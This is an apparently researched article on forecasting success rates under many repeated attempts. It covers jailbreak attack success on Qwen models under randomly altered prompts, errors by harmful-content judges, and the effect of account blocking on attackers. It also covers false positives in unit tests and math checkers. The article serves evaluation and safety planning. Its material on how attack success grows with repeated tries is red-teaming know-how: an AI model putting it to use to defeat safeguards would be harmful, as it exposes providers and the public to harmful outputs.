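With Granite labels, the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta law. The power law's errors ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 20. On the larger model, the Beta law was not clearly better than the power law.

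The difference between the log-normal and Beta forecasts can be negligible for someone who only needs the attack success rate. On the 3B model with Granite labels, the two are equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverge only when the failure rate falls below 0.1%, which is less than half a request out of 400.

The test also used much more data than "up to 100" suggests. For each request, Biroli drew 300 answers to each of 100 altered prompts. These 30,000 answers are three times as many as in the run the fit was supposed to predict. The test checks whether the law describes success with new prompt variants, but it doesn't show that 100 answers per request would be enough to forecast as well. It is also unclear from the description whether the Beta fit used all 300 answers per variant. If it didn't, less data could explain part of its larger error.

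How well the log-normal law performs also depends on how it is fitted. The first version of Biroli's paper estimated each request's barriers separately and dropped requests with fewer than three successes. With that method, the log-normal law did worse than the Beta law when both judges had to agree. Its error was 0.17 on the 3B model, compared with 0.10 for the Beta law, and 0.22 on the 7B model, compared with 0.15. The newer method keeps requests with no successes and treats their barriers as too high to measure.

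Biroli tested the forecasts on new requests by fitting the log-normal law to a random half of the 400 requests and predicting results for the other half. In five of the six combinations of model and labels, the average error was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for the Beta law. The exception was the 3B model with Granite labels, where the error was 0.46 for the log-normal law and 0.59 for the Beta law. In that case, one or two requests determined the failure rate at large k, and a fit to other requests could not predict how hard those would be.

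A smaller test used 200 HarmBench requests, fits to 50 prompt variants, and a separate run of 1,950 attempts on the 3B model. With Granite labels, the errors were 0.11 for the log-normal law, 0.19 for the Beta law and 0.78 for the power law. With the stricter labels, 86 or 135 of the requests never succeeded, and all three laws were accurate to within 0.04. When so many requests never succeed, the failure rate changes little, so almost any smooth curve fits.

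### Does the number of requests cause the crossover?

Biroli tested the effect of benchmark size by drawing random subsets of several sizes from the 400 requests, 300 subsets per size. The failure rate in each subset followed the fitted log-normal law until the subset's hardest request accounted for most of the remaining failures, then fell exponentially. This change came at a larger k in larger subsets, as expected if it results from the limited number of requests. If every possible request had at least some fixed chance of success, the change would eventually stop moving to larger k as the subsets grew.

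The test can't rule out such a limit just beyond the range of the data. Even if 400 randomly chosen requests all have success rates above some value, up to about 0.75% of similar requests could still fall below it, using a 95% confidence bound. These data therefore can't show whether success rates have a true minimum or whether the lowest rate would keep falling as more requests were added.

The distribution also strongly affects how far the crossover moves. The table shows the approximate k at which the crossover begins for two benchmark sizes, based on the success rate of a typical hardest request from each distribution.

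| Requests | Log-normal fit, Qwen 3B | Log-normal fit, Qwen 7B | Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 3,000 | 89,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 11,000 | 16 million |

For Qwen 3B, whose barriers have a standard deviation of only 0.55, a benchmark with eight times as many requests moves the crossover to 1.5 times as many attempts. Moving it to 1,000 attempts would require hundreds of billions of requests. Even if Biroli's law is exactly right, Qwen 3B's crossover on any benchmark that someone could build depends much more on the model, attack and judge than on the number of requests.

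Biroli's data also support Halder and colleagues' view that attack strength matters. With half as much noise, the fitted barriers of the 3B model have a mean of 6.77 and a standard deviation of 1.60. The hardest of 400 requests would then have a success rate of about one in 78,000, compared with about one in 100 at the noise level used for the main tests. For the same number of requests, the crossover therefore takes hundreds of times as many attempts to reach with the weaker attack.

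The judge can also create a crossover. If it wrongly flags some safe answers as harmful, even an unbreakable request will have a measured success rate above zero. This seems to have affected the hardest requests for the 3B model when Granite was the judge. With HarmBench labels on the same answers, the expected crossover moves from about 100 attempts to about 20,000.

The two explanations can therefore both be right about where the crossover appears. A strong attack raises the success rate of the hardest request in the benchmark, so the exponential regime starts early enough to observe. Halder and colleagues also claim that a minimum success rate would remain even if the benchmark had unlimited requests. Biroli's subsets are evidence against this claim for one model and one kind of attack, but not for the attacks in Halder and colleagues' experiments. Biroli excludes GCG and AutoDAN from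 the theory because they search for effective text instead of drawing each alteration independently.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Biroli did runs of 10,000 attempts only on the two Qwen models. Biroli also fitted the law to an untuned Qwen model, a Llama model and a Gemma model, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but used only 100 requests and 40 prompt variants for each. Biroli tested a version of the attack that scrambles the text, as in the original jailbreaking experiments, using 100 variants on one model. Frontier models were not tested because of the computing cost and the companies' terms of service.

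Hughes and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on larger commercial models, but much of the left tail remained. About 17 of the 159 requests were still unbroken for GPT-4o and 35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the data didn't reach the exponential regime. The curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downward, as it would if the exponent were rising. But the power laws that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to six of the models all predicted higher success rates at 10,000 attempts than were measured, which is the opposite of what a rising exponent should cause. The manual review of successes may explain this discrepancy, so the commercial data don't clearly favor either side.

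Feng and colleagues' forecasts fit Biroli's account better. Their anchored formula, which keeps the exponent fixed, underestimated attack success in nine of 12 combinations, as it would if the exponent kept rising. Their tests stopped at 1,000 attempts, where the resulting error is still modest.

The exponent may also rise on math problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failure rate on MATH was 17.1% at 100 attempts, 6.7% at 1,000 and 1.6% at 10,000, so the average exponent was 0.41 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.63 between 1,000 and 10,000. But the 1.6% represents only two unsolved problems out of 128. If four had remained unsolved, the second exponent would have been 0.33, and the curve would have seemed to flatten.

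As of early December 2026, neither Halder and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues appear to have published a reply to Biroli, and no one appears to have repeated the 10,000-attempt comparison on a larger model. Until that happens, a forecast with a fixed exponent is risky for safety planning, because it would overstate how many requests a model can withstand if the exponent rises. An evaluator with 100 attempts per request can fit both a Beta and a log-normal distribution and report both forecasts. For the Qwen 7B example, the two forecasts give an attack success rate of 86% to 93% at 1,000 attempts.

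## When attempts are not independent or the checker is wrong

Forecasts of success at large k assume that attempts at a problem are independent draws with a fixed success rate p, and that the checker correctly identifies successes. If attempts repeat one another, 1,000 of them may be no more likely to solve the problem than 100 independent attempts. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, enough attempts will make almost any problem look solved.

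### Attempts that repeat one another

Suppose a service stores its answers and returns each one ten times before it generates a new one. A user who makes 1,000 attempts gets only 100 independent draws. For a problem with p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63%, while the formula for 1,000 independent attempts gives 99.996%. The effective k is the number of attempts divided by the number of times each answer is returned.

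On a benchmark whose success rates follow Beta(0.4, 4), the failure rate after 1,000 such attempts is 26.4%, compared with 10.6% if the attempts were independent. At large k, the copies multiply the failure rate by a roughly constant factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. This raises the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope, so a straight line with a plausible exponent is not evidence that attempts are independent.

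Attempts can also partly repeat each other. A jailbreaker might write ten versions of a request and collect 100 answers to each. If one version in 100 always works and the others never do, a randomly chosen version succeeds 1% of the time, but the 1,000 answers contain only ten independent chances, so the attack succeeds 9.6% of the time.

Attempts can be independent even when they produce identical text. A model that writes the same wrong number in half of its attempts may still be sampling each one afresh, and p already reflects how often it does so. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Depth, Not Breadth* that the number of distinct responses divided by the number of attempts shows whether the attempts differ. A low ratio is a reason to look for stored answers or a fixed random seed, although very short answers will often repeat by chance.

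Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which can limit how much a second model adds to coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Suppose two models can each solve half of a benchmark. Together they cover 100% of it if they solve opposite halves, 75% if their halves are unrelated, and only 50% if they solve the same half. Iyengar shows that moving some attempts to a second model raises coverage only if that model does better on the problems the first one is still failing, which can't be determined from its average score alone.

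### Success rates that change from one attempt to the next

The method of Kazdan and colleagues excludes attempts that use feedback from earlier ones, because p then changes along the way. If p_j is the chance that attempt j succeeds after all earlier attempts have failed, the chance that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

Suppose a model repairs its code after each error message, and its chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per attempt. After 100 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of having succeeded. If its chance had stayed at 0.1% per attempt, that figure would be 9.5%, so a forecast based on the early attempts would be far too low.

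The success rate can also fall from one attempt to the next, for example if a model tries its most promising ideas first. If attempt j succeeds with probability p_j = 0.3/j, the chance that every attempt fails is 38% after 10 attempts, 19% after 100 and 10% after 1,000. This chance follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3 on a single problem, without any mix of difficulties.

Evaluators can often restore independence by counting a whole session as one attempt, as on SWE-bench Lite. Brown and colleagues expect that feedback from tests would make each attempt more expensive but more likely to succeed. The formula for one problem would still hold, with a higher p.

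Blocking an attacker has the opposite effect to feedback. Suppose a provider closes an account with probability q after each refusal. The attack either succeeds at once, or it fails, the account survives and the attacker is back where they started. The chance S of eventually succeeding therefore satisfies

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, so S = p/(p + q − pq)

With q = 1%, an attacker eventually succeeds 50% of the time on a request with p = 1%, 9% of the time with p = 0.1% and 1% of the time with p = 0.01%. Without blocking, all three chances approach 100% with more attempts. A test without blocking therefore overstates what one account can achieve, and a test with blocking understates what an attacker with many accounts can achieve. On a plot of the average success rate, blocking looks the same as a group of requests that never succeed.

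### How false positives accumulate

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. Let f be the probability that this happens to any one wrong attempt. If a model cannot solve a problem at all and the errors are independent, the chance that the checker rejects all k attempts is (1 − f)^k. The problem therefore looks solved with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, after 1,000 attempts.

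| False-positive rate f | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A checker that is right 99.9% of the time is accurate enough for a test with one attempt per problem, but it cannot show which problems are impossible at k = 10,000.

For a problem that the model can sometimes solve, the checker rejects an attempt with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), because the attempt must be wrong and must not be a false positive. If f is the same for every problem, the measured failure rate is the true rate multiplied by (1 − f)^k. With f = 0.1% and success rates drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), the measured failure rate after 100 attempts is 23.9% and the true rate is 26.4%, a difference that is easy to miss. After 1,000 attempts the rates are 3.9% and 10.6%, and after 10,000 they are 0.0002% and 4.2%.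 The extra factor is exponential in k, like the one Halder and colleagues attribute to strong attacks, so anyone who sees a failure curve bend downward has to rule out checker errors first.

Rejecting correct answers does much less damage. If a checker accepts only half of the correct attempts on every problem, it halves p, which has almost the same effect as halving k. With an exponent of 0.4, the failure rate at large k rises by about a third and the slope stays the same. More attempts can make up for the rejections, except on problems where the checker rejects every correct solution.

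False positives also make late successes suspect. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With f = 1%, that share is 8% for a problem with p = 10%, 50% for p = 1% and 91% for p = 0.1%. When a problem has only one or two accepted attempts out of thousands, those attempts are quite likely to be wrong, and such problems determine the left tail of the difficulty distribution.

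### How often real checkers are wrong

Proof assistants come closest to f = 0. Unit tests can be much worse, because they check only some of a program's possible inputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the share of incorrect solutions that passed all tests in a sample of 300 programming problems. The average was 8.27% with the original tests and 2.11% after generated tests were added. If f were 2.11% on every problem, 88% of impossible problems would look solved after 100 attempts. The real figure would be lower because the errors are concentrated, with only 27 problems still above 5%. The new tests also rejected some known correct solutions on 134 of the 257 problems that received them.

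Brown and colleagues found several faults in the benchmarks behind the 2024 power laws. On 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code. In 30 of these cases, even the benchmark's own solution sometimes failed. The team ran the tests for those issues 11 times and took the majority verdict. This helps, but it may not be enough with many attempts. A wrong patch that passes one run in five gets a majority of 11 runs about 1.2% of the time. If all 250 attempts are like that, there is a 95% chance that the checker accepts at least one. The overall curve looked much the same without these issues, however.

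The tests in CodeContests can reject correct solutions. Of 122 problems with known Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one output when the problem allowed several.

The checker for GSM8K compares only the final number with the answer key. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had passed this check, and more than 90% used valid reasoning. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were valid and one was not. The other three were for the problem with the wrong answer key, which lists an average loss of $3 per horse race when the correct figure is $3.50. On that problem, the 8-billion-parameter model got credit for a wrong answer that the 70-billion-parameter model never gave.

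*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to other math problems and found many more errors. Human experts re-graded solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They rejected 28% on problems where two attempts were enough to get an accepted solution, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The rejection rate rises with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. A language model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected only 7%, 10% and 13%, so using it instead of the experts would have missed most of the errors. The paper mainly concerns lucky guesses, in which flawed reasoning reaches the right number, and someone who needs only the number may not count those as errors.

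### An audit of two jailbreak judges

Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than comparing it with an answer key. Biroli hand-labeled 500 answers from the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct run with 10,000 attempts per request, without seeing the automatic judges' verdicts, and left out 37 unclear cases.

| Verdict | Share that the human called harmful |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian flags the answer | 14% |
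| HarmBench's classifier flags it | 79% |
| Both flag it | 88% |
| Neither flags it | 3% |

Granite flagged 4.4% of answers and HarmBench flagged 0.3% in a larger set of answers from the same model, so the choice of judge changes the measured success rate by a factor of about 15.

Granite's errors matter most on the 20 hardest requests. Of 97 answers to these requests that only Granite had flagged, the human judged two harmful. Biroli puts Granite's false-positive rate on these requests at about 1.4%. At that rate, if the model never fulfills a request, Granite still has an even chance of wrongly flagging at least one answer in 50 attempts. Applying one false-positive rate to the whole test would not remove this error, because the single rate that best fits all the data is only about 0.3%.

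The 3% in the last row also matters because it applies to the answers that neither judge flagged, about 3.8 million of the 4 million in the run. If that rate is accurate, both judges missed about 120,000 harmful answers, four times as many as they correctly flagged between them. The estimate is very rough because it rests on three harmful answers out of 96, but a lenient judge could make a single attempt look much less risky than it is.

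Auditing a checker well enough for a large-k forecast takes a lot of work. If the checker accepts none of n wrong answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on f is about 3/n. Keeping the chance of a spurious success below 5% at k = 1,000 requires f below about 0.005%, so the checker would have to reject all of some 60,000 wrong answers. It usually takes less work to review accepted attempts by hand, starting with the problems that have the fewest. If the reviewer rejects the only success on a problem, sampling has to resume on that problem, but it did not in the 2024 jailbreak experiment.

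### Weak models and imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) challenged the hope that a weak model with enough attempts could replace a strong one in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that had passed the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, and ran them on much larger sets of tests. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It passed the original tests, which used whole numbers, but it turned decimals into whole numbers.

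Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. More attempts can't fix this, because they produce more programs that pass the original tests without reducing the share of those that are wrong. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the accuracy of a weak model's passing programs, the weak model can't catch up no matter how many attempts it gets. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

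Extra attempts can do harm when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, submitting whatever passes is worthwhile on average only when p is greater than c·f·(1 − p). With c = 4 and f = 1%, p has to be above about 4%. After several failures, a problem is more likely to have a low p, so it can be best to give up early. With c = 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models in their main comparison, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. For some models, the limit was much higher when c was low. The effect also came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would weaken it.

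Iyengar later confirmed on HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests that a wrong program from a stronger model is *more* likely to pass the tests. This is compatible with the earlier finding because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model has p = 20% and f = 5%, and a strong one has p = 80% and f = 10%. About 17% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the strong model's. An f measured on one model's errors may therefore be too low for a better model.

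### Choosing one answer

A system that has to submit one answer faces a further loss. Suppose it picks at random among the attempts that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, each attempt passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and Iyengar's formula gives the chance of submitting a correct answer after k attempts:

(p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, which doesn't change with k. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as k grows. With f = 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer levels off at 91% for p = 1% and at 9% for p = 0.01%.

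The table applies this to a benchmark with success rates from Beta(0.4, 4) and f = 0.1% on every problem.

| Attempts k | True coverage | Coverage according to the checker | Correct answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.6% | 76.1% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 96.1% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | practically 100% | 85% |

Coverage is thus an upper limit on the accuracy of the submitted answers, and the gap between the two widens as k grows. The checker's errors have little effect when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the chance of a correct answer by at most k times the average f, which is one percentage point for ten attempts in this example.

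Many tasks have no test to run, so the system has to choose an answer another way. Brown and colleagues tried three methods on their math samples: taking the most common answer, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and counting votes weighted by those scores. All three stopped improving around 100 attempts, so the best result on MATH stayed near 41% while coverage approached 100%.

Majority voting levels off because more attempts only make it clearer which answer is most common. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over thousands of attempts is then almost always wrong, even though coverage is practically 100%. If the wrong answers are instead spread over many values, the vote is almost always right. Voting accuracy therefore converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, and rare successes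 in the left tail don't raise it.

Asking several language models to judge each answer helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If each judge independently accepted half of all wrong answers, only 14% would be accepted by that many. With many attempts, a majority vote among judges improves the submitted answers only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers. The vote met this condition on GPQA, a set of science questions, but not on MATH-500.

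Using an imperfect checker during the search can also make results worse. In verifier-guided search, a scoring model selects which partial solutions to continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that this method beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but did worse with many, because the scoring model scored some solutions incorrectly.

The plateau at 100 attempts is specific to certain selection methods, though, and better ones can go further. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had a model check its own answers and found accuracy kept improving as they scaled up this simple procedure. It raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's results above those of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

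Forecasting the accuracy of submitted answers is harder than forecasting coverage. *ROC-n-reroll*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that when the checker is imperfect, one generally cannot predict results at large k from results at small k. If the system submits its highest-scoring answer, its accuracy with 10,000 attempts depends on whether the top-scoring one in 10,000 is correct. A test with 20 attempts per problem provides little information about answers with such extreme scores.

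Labeled data on the checker's errors can partly make up for this. Iyengar's method uses a small pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, to estimate the difficulty distribution and how often the checker is wrong. Its forecasts were clearly better than a fitted power law's for software agents on SWE-bench Verified, and modestly better for code with real unit tests. They were no better for coverage alone, where checker errors don't matter, or for systems that submit the highest-scoring answer.
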